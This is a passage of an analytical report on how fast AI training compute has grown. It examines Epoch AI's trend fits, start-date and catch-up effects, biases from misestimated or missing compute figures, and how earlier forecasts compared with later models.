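| Kink | +6.2 | 3.27 | 42% | 5.6x (3.9x to 107,494x) |
| Jump allowed | +9.5 | 3.28 | 46% | 4.6x (2.4x to 162 million x) |
| Hyperbola | +2.7 | 3.24 | 24% | – |

A positive BIC difference favours the straight line. The hyperbola has a lower cross-validation error, but by much less than the uncertainty in those errors. Epoch AI concluded that no alternative was robustly better than steady exponential growth, but that it could not rule out an acceleration.

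The figure of 107,494x per year results from letting the break fall close to the end of the data. Epoch AI requires at least ten models on each side of the break, but this does little to prevent the problem, because at the 2023 rate of about 64 models a year, ten models can cover less than two months. For a segment that short, the standard error of the slope is about 6 OOM per year, even when the later line has to start where the earlier one ends.

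Growth of 107,494x per year, or 5.0 OOM, is well within that error. Over two months it is roughly a sevenfold rise, which can happen by chance if a few large models come out after a few small ones. The procedure tries every permitted date and keeps the best fit, so it is likely to find such sequences in some bootstrap samples. The 90% interval for the date of the kink runs from November 2013 to October 2023, covering most of the period.

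A minimum length in years would prevent many of these extreme slopes, but it would also make a recent acceleration impossible to detect until enough time had passed.

The preference for a straight line is weak evidence against a change in growth, because the test could have missed a large one. If the 333 models' dates are distributed roughly like those in the later list, the standard error of a change in slope in late 2018 is about 0.11 OOM per year. BIC penalizes a kink's two extra parameters by 11.6 points, so it would favor a kink only if the slope changed by about 3.4 standard errors, or 0.38 OOM per year. That is equivalent to growth rising by a factor of 2.4, for example from 3x to 7.3x per year.

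Epoch AI's best-fitting kink was in December 2018, with growth of 5.6x per year afterwards. Given the overall rate of 4.1x, earlier growth must have been about 3x. An acceleration from 3x to 5.6x is too small for this test to confirm, but it matters for forecasts, because five years of growth at 5.6x would give more than four times as much compute as five years at 4.1x.

The result changes with the later list. Fitting a trend with a kink at the end of 2018 to the yearly averages up to September 2025 gives growth of about 2.6x before the kink and 6.8x after it. This fit's BIC is about 9 points better than the straight line's. If the data stop in May 2024, the straight line's BIC is about 2 points better, so adding the last 16 months of models reverses the preference.

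Those months contain almost no small models. Models below 10^21 FLOP make up 29% of the list's entries for both 2021 and 2022, 19% for 2023 and 3% (2 of 76) for 2024 and 2025 combined. Developers may have stopped producing notable results with so little compute, but the list may also be missing recent small models. Small academic models often qualify through citations, which take years to accumulate, and Epoch AI says that less prominent releases can take months to enter its database. If more small models from 2024 and 2025 are added later, the estimated growth after 2018 will fall, and the straight line may again have the better BIC.

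## The current headline: language models since 2020

The growth rate that Epoch AI now shows on its dashboard follows only the largest language models, so missing small models affect it less. In the version of 5 November 2026, training compute for these frontier models has grown 5x per year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Estimates for closely related samples range from 4.2x to 10.9x per year, and much of the spread comes from differences in the start date.

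### What the 5x figure rests on

The dashboard doesn't give an interval, the number of models or the date of the latest one. A 2026 summary of key findings from Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4x to 6x and lists Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run.

The dashboard also puts the rise since 2020 among "top-5" models at about 10,000-fold. At 5x per year, that rise would take 5.7 years, from January 2020 to September 2025. If the fit ran to November 2026, the rise would be about 60,000-fold. Because 10,000 is a round number, it is only weak evidence that the sample contains few or no models from 2026. The sample also excludes some later candidates, such as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, because Epoch AI has no compute figures for them.

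The closest documented fit is in Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, a draft from about mid-2025 on a test version of the institute's website. It estimates that training compute has grown 4.8x per year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4.1x to 5.6x and an R² of 0.91. Epoch AI's page on the same subject on the main site does not include this estimate. To select the sample, Epoch AI took all models whose listed domains include language, kept those in the top 5 by training compute at release, and dropped those from before 2020, leaving 42 models.

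The same rule is easy to apply to the list that Epoch AI publishes with its trend for notable models, which runs to September 2025. It also selects 42 models, from Google's chatbot Meena in January 2020 to Grok 4. A straight line through them gives 4.8x per year, with an R² of 0.91 and a 90% interval of 4.2x to 5.5x. This refit is not an Epoch AI result, and the match is partly luck, since the draft seems to predate Grok 4. Still, it makes it likely that the dashboard's 5x is the same estimate, rounded or slightly updated. (A rate of 4.8x means a doubling time of 5.3 months. The dashboard's 5.2 months fits growth of 4.9x or 5.0x.)

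The R² is high in large part because the selection rule leaves a scatter of only about 0.33 OOM around the line. The interval again treats PaLM and its three derivatives as independent observations.

A few models at either end of the window noticeably change the slope. Without Grok 3 and Grok 4, growth since 2020 drops from 4.8x to 4.5x per year. It also drops to 4.5x if two small early models are excluded instead, Microsoft's Turing-NLG of February 2020 and Google's ByT5 of May 2021. Those two qualify only because the ranking is limited to language models; in a ranking of all models, game-playing systems such as AlphaStar would have kept them out of the top 5.

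### How a late start makes a steep slope

In its 2024 analysis, Epoch AI found much faster growth in language models' training compute when it used an earlier start date. It chose June 2017, the month the Transformer paper came out, because it had only 21 compute estimates for notable language models from before then.

| Language models to May 2024 | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
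| All notable, from June 2017 | 9.5x | 7.4x to 12.2x |
| Top 10, one straight line | 10.0x | 8.3x to 12.0x |
| Top 10, after a kink in June 2020 | 5.0x | 3.1x to 7.3x |
| Top 10, after a break in June 2020 with a jump allowed | 6.7x | 3.5x to 9.3x |

Epoch AI explains the difference as a catch-up effect. Language models started out far smaller than the largest models of other kinds. As they became more popular, their developers could quickly scale them up to sizes that others had already reached. Once language models were the largest, further growth required training runs bigger than anyone had attempted.

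The arithmetic is simple. While a field is catching up,

growth of the field = growth of the frontier + gap / time taken to close it

with growth in OOM per year and the gap in OOM. Suppose the frontier grows by 0.7 OOM per year, or 5x. A new field starts 3 OOM below it and draws level after three years. During those years the field grows by 0.7 + 3/3, or 1.7 OOM per year, which is 50x. Afterwards it can grow only as fast as the frontier. With one model at the start of each year from year 0 to year 7, the slope of a straight line depends on where the window opens.

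| Window | Slope (OOM per year) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Year 0 to year 7 | 1.10 | 12.7x |
| Year 1 to year 7 | 0.99 | 9.7x |
| Year 2 to year 7 | 0.84 | 7.0x |
| Year 3 to year 7 | 0.70 | 5.0x |

The first three rates are mixtures of 50x and 5x growth, so none of them describes any year in the example. Extrapolating them would soon put the field's largest model above the largest model of any kind.

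OpenAI's early GPT models show the same thing with real figures. GPT-1, from June 2018, used 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP in Epoch AI's later list. The largest training run at the time was for an image classifier, ResNeXt-101 32x48d, which used 8.7 × 10^21. Two years later GPT-3 used 3.1 × 10^23, the most of any model in the list up to then. Compute grew about 17,000-fold from GPT-1 to GPT-3. The first factor of about 480 closed the gap to the image classifier, and the remaining factor of 36 was growth beyond it. On a log scale, closing the gap accounts for 63% of the rise.

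The later list also allows a check on the start date. The next table applies the top-5 rule for language models to the list and moves the start of the window, while the end stays in September 2025. The intervals come from the standard formula. (The counts leave out one 2019 model that tied for fifth place.)

| Window starts | Models | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | 57 | 6.4x | 5.8x to 7.1x |
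| January 2018 | 55 | 6.0x | 5.4x to 6.6x |
| January 2019 | 52 | 5.4x | 4.9x to 6.0x |
| January 2020 | 42 | 4.8x | 4.2x to 5.5x |
| January 2021 | 37 | 5.1x | 4.4x to 6.0x |
| January 2022 | 27 | 4.9x | 3.7x to 6.3x |

Estimated growth falls as the start year moves later, up to 2020, and then stays at about 5x, much as in the invented example. This supports starting the headline estimate in 2020. The headline still depends on that choice, because starting two years earlier would have raised it to 6x using the same list.

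For models of all kinds, the choice of start year affects the estimate less. Applying the top-5 rule to the whole list gives growth of 4.8x per year from 2018 and 4.5x from 2020. The catch-up explanation predicts this smaller difference, because the frontier as a whole has nothing to catch up with.

However, part of the steep slope comes from starting the window in June 2017, just after an unusually large model, which weakens this explanation. Google's translation system of September 2016 was also a language model, and at 6.6 × 10^21 FLOP it was the largest model of any kind in the later list at that time. From that system to GPT-3, the record for language models grew 47-fold in 44 months, or only 2.9x per year. The window excludes Google's system and starts with much smaller models, such as the original Transformer at 7.4 × 10^18 FLOP.

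Catching up also cannot fully explain the 9.5x growth among all notable language models, because the small models of older designs that cluster around 2018 steepen this line too. For this broader group, a straight line had a better BIC than a kinked one by 10.5 points, so there is no clear sign of the 2020 slowdown seen in the top 10.

### How firm is the 5.0x after the break?

The methods used for frontier models give fairly strong evidence of a break in the trend for the top 10 language models. Compared with a straight line, a kinked trend improves BIC by 14.9 points and lowers the cross-validation error from 0.51 to 0.42. It was preferred in 98% of Epoch AI's bootstrap samples.

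The growth rate after the break is much less certain. A fit that allows a jump at the break gives 6.7x, while one with only a kink gives 5.0x. The jump improves the BIC by 0.6 points, far too little to choose between the two. Epoch AI lists the fit with a jump as preferred in the appendix to its analysis but reports the kink in the main text. Cross-validation slightly favours the kink (0.42 against 0.44).

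GPT-3 probably explains some of the difference. It came out on 28 May 2020, at the estimated break, and used about three times as much training compute as any earlier language model. It therefore flattens the later part of the kinked line, as the AlphaGo systems did in the frontier trend. A fit with a jump can start its later part lower, among the smaller models that followed GPT-3.

Epoch AI labels the interval of 3.1x to 7.3x as 90% in the main text and 80% in its summary of results. If it is an 80% interval, the 90% interval would run from about 2.7x to 8.1x. Both ranges include 4x and 7x, so the data to May 2024 could not distinguish between those growth rates, and Epoch AI noted that growth of up to 7x was possible. The later list narrows the range mainly because it adds 16 months of models.

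Reasoning training, the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to work through problems step by step, is a newer case of catching up. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* puts the growth of its compute at about 10x every three to five months, compared with 4x to 5x per year for pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of text. Even the slower of the reasoning rates is about 250x per year. For one version of OpenAI's o1, reasoning training probably took less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o. Starting from 10%, it would catch up with pre-training in about four to seven months. After that, it could keep growing 250x per year only if total training compute grew nearly as fast.

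### Trends for single companies

Epoch AI also fitted trends for three developers, using models that ranked in the top 10 of their developer's releases when they came out.

| Developer | Window to May 2024 starts | Growth per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August 2017 | 5.3x | 2.5x to 10.2x |
| Google DeepMind | July 2012 | 4.9x | 3.8x to 6.1x |
| Meta | July 2015 | 7.1x | 4.8x to 10.1x |
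| OpenAI, five flagship GPT models only | not given | 10.9x | 4.0x to 62.6x |

(Epoch AI gives the intervals as 90%, except that it labels Meta's as 90% in one place and 80% in another.)

Epoch AI took the first three rows as a sign that growth of 5x per year might also apply to individual companies. The results are compatible with that, but OpenAI's interval is also compatible with growth of 3x or 10x. The company fits also add little independent evidence, because these three developers built many of the models in the frontier sample. Meta's faster growth could be another case of catching up, though its interval overlaps both of the others.

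With so few models, including or excluding a single one can change the fitted trend. Epoch AI excluded from OpenAI's trend a small image model in the December 2014 paper on Adam, a training method, because the paper predates the company's official start and was not meant to advance the state of the art. Both are good reasons. The later list gives that model 6.2 × 10^14 FLOP, almost a million times less than OpenAI's first game-playing system of August 2017. It would have been the earliest point by more than two years and the smallest by far, so including it would have made the line much steeper.

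For Google DeepMind, BIC and cross-validation favour different trends. BIC favours a kink in January 2018 over a straight line by 26 points, and a break with a jump by 34. Growth after the break is 3.5x with the kink and 5.2x with the jump. Epoch AI kept the straight line because it had the smallest cross-validation error. The company's sample includes the AlphaGo systems, released just before the estimated break, so the 3.5x probably has the same cause as the low rate after the kink in the frontier trend.

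The GPT trend is the clearest example of an estimate too uncertain to use. Its five models are presumably GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, for which the later list gives growth of 11.8x per year. When five models are bootstrapped, about one draw in ten contains only one or two different models. A draw with only GPT-1 and GPT-2, which came out eight and a half months apart and differ in training compute by a factor of about 100, gives growth of more than 700x per year. Such draws help explain why the interval reaches 62.6x.

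The line also spans two very different periods, since compute grew about 130x per year from GPT-1 to GPT-3 but only 4.5x per year from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Epoch AI itself called the trend "incredibly noisy" and thought that a slowing trend would fit better. Later models are consistent with a slowdown. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, used ten times as much compute as GPT-4 in the later list, or 3.2x growth per year. GPT-5 then used less pre-training compute than its predecessor, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer.

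### Whether 4.2x, 4.8x and 5x disagree

Epoch AI's lowest recent estimate is that training compute grew 4.2x per year, with a range of 3.7x to 4.6x, for frontier models of all kinds since 2018. The estimate comes from a breakdown of compute growth into faster chips, more chips and longer training.

That range excludes 4.8x, but it is only an 80% interval, running from the 10th to the 90th percentile of 500 bootstrap draws. A 90% interval would be about 3.6x to 4.8x, which overlaps about half of the interval for the language-model estimate. The two slopes differ by 0.06 OOM per year, with a 90% interval of −0.03 to 0.15 if the estimates were independent. They share many models, so this interval is probably too wide, which makes the test lenient. But the two samples differ in their models, their dates and the size of the top group, so there is no reason to expect exactly the same slope from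 both.

Epoch AI tested two of these choices. Using the top 5, 10 or 15 models made no statistically significant difference to the slope. This is reassuring because Epoch AI's dashboard defines "frontier" as the top 5, while its database page uses the top 10. Starting in 2017, 2018 or 2019 also gave very similar results. Epoch AI did not test a 2020 start, but the later list suggests that it would not have raised the estimate for models of all kinds.

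Missing data had a larger effect in the same study. Multiplying the separate trends for chip speed, number of chips and training time gives only 3.6x per year. Each trend comes from a different subset of models, because developers often disclose one of the three quantities but not the others. When Epoch AI instead multiplied the quantities for each model that had data on all three, growth was 4.3x per year.

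Revisions to the database may explain most of the remaining gap. The later list gives 4.8x for the top 5 of all models since 2018, so reaching that rate doesn't require restricting the data to language models or starting later. The 4.2x estimate probably used an earlier version in which AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero had far higher compute figures. Both models are from 2017, before the window starts, but with those figures they would still take two of the top 5 places for several years. Restoring their figures to more than 10^23 FLOP removes six smaller models, including GPT-2 and Google's Switch, from the top 5 between 2019 and early 2021. Growth since 2018 then falls from 4.8x to 4.5x, and to 4.4x if the data also stop in May 2024. This rough calculation uses a top 5, whereas Epoch AI's main result used a top 10.

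The three figures are therefore compatible. The 5x and the 4.8x are probably the same estimate, and the 4.2x comes from an overlapping sample with somewhat different data. The choice of figure still matters for projections, because five years of growth at 5x a year gives 2.4 times as much compute as five years at 4.2x.

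## When the compute figures themselves are wrong or missing

Every interval so far is calculated on the assumption that the compute figures are right apart from random error. That assumption may not hold. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and that outsiders had typically overestimated their compute. If recent figures are too high and older ones are not, the fitted trend is too steep, and neither the standard formula nor the bootstrap accounts for that error.

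### What Anthropic disclosed

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave the 10^26 figure during a debate about how AI companies should pace their work. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed common limits based on pretraining loss, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Kaplan (2026) responded by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, some models below the 10^26 figure set new performance records, which Kaplan attributes to rapid progress in algorithms.

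Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish published the same figure that day. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish acknowledged the disclosure had a competitive downside, which is why companies usually keep such figures secret. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, notes McCandlish's clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so leaving out that stage cannot explain why the figure is so low.

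Anthropic gave no figure for any single model, only a ceiling for most of them. A statistician can use a ceiling in a regression by scoring each possible trend line on how likely a value below the ceiling would be if that line were correct. But that requires knowing which models the ceiling applies to.

The largest models may still have used more than 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic's 2026 releases range from small Haiku models to large Fable models, so the smaller models could make up most of the total. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, considered the statement consistent with Mythos, Fable and probably Opus 5.5 having used more than 10^26 FLOP. A frontier trend depends mainly on the largest models.

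The two organisations may also count compute differently. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes the ceiling as applying to a single training run. Epoch AI also counts the compute used to train any pretrained model that a developer builds on. A model trained further from an earlier one could therefore be below 10^26 on one count and above it on the other.

The 5x headline figure comes from a dashboard dated 5 November, a month before the disclosure, and its sample probably contains few or no models from 2026. Correcting the 2026 Claude models would therefore hardly change the figure. The same kind of error may also affect estimates for 2024 and 2025, and that would matter more because the sample includes models from those years.

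### How estimates can drift upwards together

Nesov's own guess, for example, fell to about a quarter of its earlier value after the disclosure. Nesov had put the initial training of the Opus 4 models at 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the output of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips computing in FP8, an 8-bit number format. Afterwards Nesov thought the output of about 25,000 chips in BF16, a 16-bit format, was more likely. Halving the number of chips halves the estimate, and the change of format halves it again, because an H100 performs about half as many operations per second in BF16. The new guess is therefore about 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

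Epoch AI counts each operation as one regardless of number format, so a wrong guess about the format directly changes the compute figure. This error can grow over time. According to Nesov, FP8 is usually about twice as fast as BF16 on older chips but 4.4 times as fast on Nvidia's newer Rubin chips. Wrongly assuming FP8 would inflate an estimate by 0.3 orders of magnitude on the older chips and 0.64 on the newer ones.

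Estimates based on benchmark scores can drift upwards too. When developers disclose little, Epoch AI can fit a curve of scores against compute for models with known compute, then use it to estimate another model's compute from its scores. For leading language models from 2024, it restricted the fit to models at least about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. But if algorithms keep improving after the curve is fitted, newer models reach the same scores with less compute, and the curve overestimates what they used. Nesov guesses that techniques new in 2026 have the same effect as about tripling compute. If so, a model trained with them on 10^26 FLOP would score like one trained without them on 3 × 10^26.

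Even a small annual gain in efficiency affects measured growth if the curve doesn't account for it. If true compute growth were 4x per year, leaving out an efficiency gain of 1.25x per year would produce a measured 5x.

Reinforcement learning makes benchmark scores an even less reliable guide to training compute. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, 0.279, but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on Anthropic's combined index of benchmarks. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 on that index and GPT-4.5 only 137, although GPT-4.5 had the lower pretraining loss. Compute estimates read from a curve of scores against compute could therefore be much too high for models with such gains. Epoch AI advises leaving out these estimates when studying how benchmark scores depend on compute, and its database has a field for filtering them out. Refitting the growth trend without them would also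 be a useful check.

Other assumptions pull estimates towards the existing trend. If a developer does not name its chips, Epoch AI may infer them from the institution and the year. It may also base the training time on typical runs. Such estimates make the points look less scattered than they are and can hide a real change in growth.

A company's total compute spending can't replace figures for single training runs. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. This total also covers experiments and serving customers. If the share that goes to the largest run falls, an estimate based on total spending will overstate how fast the largest runs are growing.

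### Errors that widen the interval and errors that tilt the line

Least squares makes it possible to separate the effect of errors from the true trend:

measured slope = true slope + slope of a line fitted to the errors alone

Errors in the compute figures that are independent and unrelated to date have no trend on average, so they widen the interval around the estimated growth rate without biasing the estimate. The estimate is biased only when the average error changes over time.

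If the error rises steadily from zero to d OOM over T years, it adds d/T to the slope. If instead all models in the last fraction f of the window are too high by d, and dates are evenly spread, it adds

6·d·f·(1 − f) / T

The table applies both formulas to a six-year window with measured growth of 5x per year. The error is 0.5 OOM, or about threefold.

| Models with overestimated compute | Added to slope (OOM per year) | True growth per year |
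|---|---|---|
| All, by the same factor | 0 | 5.0x |
| All, with the error rising steadily to 0.5 OOM | 0.083 | 4.1x |
| Last six months only | 0.038 | 4.6x |
| Last year only | 0.069 | 4.3x |
| Last two years only | 0.111 | 3.9x |
| Last three years only | 0.125 | 3.7x |

The bias is largest when the error affects half the window. If analysts keep overestimating the compute of new models by the same factor, the bias in a growing window rises and then falls, even though no individual estimate improves.

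Long windows are much less sensitive to such errors. In the trend for all notable models since 2010, an error of 0.5 OOM in the last year would change the slope by only 0.011 OOM per year, lowering growth from 4.7x to 4.6x. In the language-model sample from January 2020 to September 2025, the same error would lower growth from 4.8x to about 4.0x. This assumes that every model in the last year is off by 0.5 OOM. If only a quarter of them are, the average error is a quarter as large, and growth in the language-model sample falls to 4.6x.

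A gradual drift in the compute figures is especially hard to detect because the drift is a straight line, so it tilts the fitted line without moving the points further from it. The standard error stays the same, and R² rises because the line is steeper. Only outside information, such as a developer's own figures, can reveal the problem.

### When the missing models are not a random sample

Fewer than 40% of the models in Epoch AI's database have a compute figure. The missing figures bias the slope when a model's chance of lacking one depends on its compute. Statisticians call such data *missing not at random*. If figures are missing more often in recent years, but equally often for large and small models, the estimate only becomes less precise.

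Suppose developers release three models at the start of each year from year 0 to year 5. Each year, one model is on a training compute trend that grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude (OOM) per year, one is 0.5 OOM above it, and one is 0.5 OOM below it. In each of the last two years, one model has no compute figure.

| Missing in the last two years | Slope | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 5.0x |
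| The largest | 0.65 | 4.4x |
| The middle one | 0.70 | 5.0x |
| The smallest | 0.75 | 5.7x |

All three incomplete samples have 16 models, but their growth estimates range from 4.4x to 5.7x because they omit different models. Omissions also affect estimates from real samples. Leaving Grok 3 and Grok 4 out of the language-model sample lowered its estimated growth rate from 4.8x to 4.5x, and a shortage of small recent models probably makes the trend for all notable models steeper.

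In a top-5 sample, a smaller model also takes the missing run's place, which lowers the end of the trend line further.

Anthropic's disclosure showed that previously undisclosed runs at a leading developer were smaller than outsiders had thought. This weakens the assumption that published trends are too low because secrecy mostly hides the largest runs. The finding may not apply to other companies. According to IT之家, McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors but has no access to their figures.

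Unreleased models are missing as well. 机器之心 describes three that appear on Anthropic's charts, from August, September and November 2026. The August model's pretraining loss was 0.238, almost the same as the 0.237 of Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model.

A constant delay between training and release moves the trend line to the right without changing its slope, but a growing delay flattens it. If the delay grows by λ years for each year of training dates, the slope falls from b to b/(1 + λ). For example, a delay that increased from three to nine months over five years would turn true growth of 5x per year into a measured 4.3x. This would partly offset an upward drift in the compute estimates.

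### How one wrong figure changes the ranking

An error in one model's compute can also change which other models are in a frontier sample. An Opus 4 model would rank above GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI lists at about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, if it used Nesov's old guess of 3 × 10^26, but below it on the new guess of 7.5 × 10^25. If the old figure puts the model in the top 5 by mistake, it displaces another model and raises the compute that later models need to be included.

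A model with an overestimated compute figure stays in the ranking until enough newer models exceed that figure. If the compute needed to enter the ranking grows by g orders of magnitude (OOM) per year, an overestimate of d OOM keeps the model in the ranking for an extra d/g years. At 5x growth per year, a threefold overestimate adds about eight months. Epoch AI's two figures for AlphaGo Zero differ by a factor of about 250, or 2.4 OOM, which adds more than three years at the same growth rate. That is why correcting the figures for the AlphaGo systems changed the top 5 into early 2021.

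Selecting the models with the highest estimated compute can turn even purely random errors into a bias, because a model is more likely to be selected if its compute was overestimated. Suppose the true compute of models released in the same year has a standard deviation of 1.3 OOM, and the analyst keeps the top tenth by estimated compute. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.29 OOM, the average estimate for the selected models is 0.06 OOM above the average true compute of the true top tenth. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.61 OOM, the difference is 0.24 OOM.

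If developers disclosed less each year, so that errors grew from the first size to the second over six years, selection would add 0.03 OOM per year to the slope. Measured growth of 5x per year would then correspond to true growth of 4.7x, even though the full set of estimates was unbiased. The effect is smaller if researchers already adjust very high estimates downwards.

机器之心 reports that Kaplan's post also raises the possibility that a developer might in future stay at the frontier of capability without any training run above 10^26 FLOP. A top-5 sample would then leave out some of the most capable models even if every compute figure were correct.

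### Using confidence grades as weights

Analysts can use Epoch AI's confidence grades to account for unequal errors in compute estimates. Epoch AI grades an estimate "confident" when a developer reports the figures directly, or when the only uncertain step is small, such as estimating what share of a chip's speed the training run achieved. The estimate for MedBERT is less certain because its developers reported training it for a week on one chip but did not report the arithmetic precision, which could change the result by a factor of 4. The estimate for GPT-4 is "speculative" because it relies on secondhand reports of the model's hardware and training time.

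Epoch AI's main fits appear to weight all models equally, since an unweighted line fitted to its published list of models reproduces the language-model estimate and nearly the same interval. The 2022 study added noise to its compute figures, but used the same factor-of-two range for every model.

A weighted regression would instead give each model a weight of

1 / (s² + e²)

Here s is the scatter of true compute around the trend and e is the standard deviation of the estimation error. Dividing the grades' 90% bounds by 1.645 gives e if the errors are normal on a log scale. The table uses the observed scatter for s, which is somewhat too high because it includes some estimation error.

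| Grade | 90% bounds | e (OOM) | Relative weight, notable models (s = 1.8) | Relative weight, top-5 language models (s = 0.33) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | factor of 3 | 0.29 | 1 | 1 |
| Likely | factor of 10 | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| Speculative | factor of 31 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.21 |

Weighting estimates by confidence would make little difference for notable models, because their true compute varies so much that a speculative estimate is nearly as informative as a confident one. For the top language models, a speculative estimate would count only a fifth as much as a confident one, so the trend would depend mostly on well-documented models, including those whose developers publish their training details. If secretive developers scale at a different rate, the weighted slope would be more precise but less representative of the frontier.

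The grades are also an imperfect measure of errors in the compute figures. Epoch AI bases each grade on the most uncertain of three quantities: compute, number of parameters and size of the training dataset. A model with well-documented compute can therefore get a low grade because the size of its dataset is uncertain.

The language models' scatter of 0.33 OOM is smaller than the error implied by either of the two lower grades. The grades may be too cautious for these models, most of the models may have the highest grade, or the errors may be shared across models. The top-5 rule also removes models with low compute figures, including those whose compute was badly underestimated. A tight fit is therefore weak evidence that the figures are accurate.

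Using the grades to widen the interval avoids shifting weight towards open developers. The 90% interval for growth since 2020 would widen from 4.2x–5.5x to about 3.6x–6.4x if each of the 42 language models had an independent error of the size implied by a grade of "likely", on top of the observed scatter.

A much smaller error has the same effect if models share it. If all models from the last two years of the sample had one common error of the "confident" size, equally likely to be too high or too low, the interval would again be about 3.6x to 6.4x. A bootstrap can include this shared error by drawing one error for the whole group in each refit instead of a separate one for each model. The size of the shared error is hard to choose, because "most under 10^26" is very little to calibrate it with.

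## Testing the growth rates against later models

Models released after an estimate are the best test of it. Extrapolating OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time overestimates GPT-4's training compute by a factor of thousands, while extrapolating the large-scale trend from the 2022 study underestimates it about tenfold. Growth of 4x to 5x per year from GPT-3 matched the largest runs up to mid-2025. The largest run with a published estimate in late 2026 is below the range projected by those rates.

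### Intervals for a slope and for a new model

A confidence interval for the slope covers only the uncertainty in the average growth rate. A *prediction interval* is a range for the compute of one new model, so it must also allow for the uncertain height of the line and for the model's own distance from it. For a model released at date t0, the standard error of the forecast is

SE(new model) = s · √(1 + 1/n + (t0 − mean t)² / (n · sd(t)²))

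The 1 under the root accounts for the scatter of individual models around the line, and 1/n accounts for uncertainty in the line's height. The last term accounts for uncertainty in the slope, and it grows with the distance between t0 and the average date of the sample.

The six invented models used earlier to explain standard errors span years 0 to 5, with an average date of 2.5 and s = 0.35 OOM. The line fitted to them reaches 10^25 FLOP in year 7.

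| Uncertainty included | Standard error (OOM) | 90% range around 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Slope only, applied from the end of the line in year 5 | 0.17 | factor of 2.3 either way |
| Height and slope of the line | 0.40 | factor of 7 |
| Height, slope and scatter of a new model | 0.53 | factor of 13 |

Extending the line at the two ends of the slope interval gives the first range, which is far too narrow to predict the training compute of any single model.

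Even the widest range applies to a typical new model, not to one that sets a record. If the scatter is normally distributed, the largest of ten new models lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the trend line. For the top-5 language models, which have a scatter of 0.33 OOM, this is about a factor of three. A correct trend line will therefore usually look too low next to the latest record. Starting the forecast from an earlier record removes much of this bias, but any peculiarity of that model then carries over into the forecast.

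### The 3.4-month trend

OpenAI's trend was already too high when GPT-3 came out. Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, a CSET brief with the same title as OpenAI's post, calculated that the trend implied a run of 20,000 petaflop/s-days by then, but GPT-3 took about 3,600. The trend implied just over a million petaflop/s-days, or about 9 × 10^25 FLOP, by the end of 2021. Megatron-Turing, announced that October, used about a hundredth of that amount.

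Lohn and Musser then estimated the cost of continuing the trend. At the cloud prices of the time, the training run implied for the end of 2021 would have cost more than $450 million. By October 2022, the largest run would have cost as much as the National Ignition Facility, a $3.5 billion American laser laboratory, and by June 2026 more than the annual output of the US economy. Even if the compute available per dollar doubled every two years, the cost would have overtaken US output by May 2027, only 11 months later. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest, if it had not already done so.

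They were right, and their argument did not depend on a statistical test for a break, because a budget limit can rule out a long extrapolation even when the past data fit a straight line. Their description of past growth was less accurate. They wrote that the 3.4-month doubling time had continued more or less uninterrupted up to GPT-3, but they also put the rise from AlexNet to GPT-3 at 600,000-fold, which over 92 months is a doubling every 4.8 months.

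Extending the trend to GPT-4 makes the error much larger. The next table, which is not from Lohn and Musser, applies a 3.4-month doubling time from three starting points up to March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, and compares the results with Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Starting point | Forecast for March 2023 (FLOP) | Forecast divided by GPT-4's compute |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | 8 × 10^28 | 4,000 |
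| Fitted line at AlphaGo Zero's date | 8 × 10^27 | 360 |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | 3 × 10^26 | 14 |

The first forecast is so high partly because AlphaGo Zero was far above the trend. But the growth rate was also too high, since the forecast from GPT-3 is 14 times too high after less than three years. From AlphaGo Zero to GPT-4, compute grew about 130-fold, doubling every 9.2 months.

A prediction interval would have shown how uncertain a forecast so far ahead is when it rests on twelve models. The formula above gives a 95% interval for March 2023 of about 6 × 10^23 to 3 × 10^32 FLOP for the twelve-model fit to OpenAI's data. GPT-4 is inside this interval, although it lies more than 600 times below the extended line. Because the interval spans almost nine orders of magnitude, GPT-4 falling inside it is very weak evidence for the fitted growth rate.

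### The large-scale trend of 2022

Sevilla and colleagues' large-scale trend, with a doubling time of 9.9 months, reached 8 × 10^23 FLOP in early 2022. Extending the trend by 13 months gives 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP, about a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

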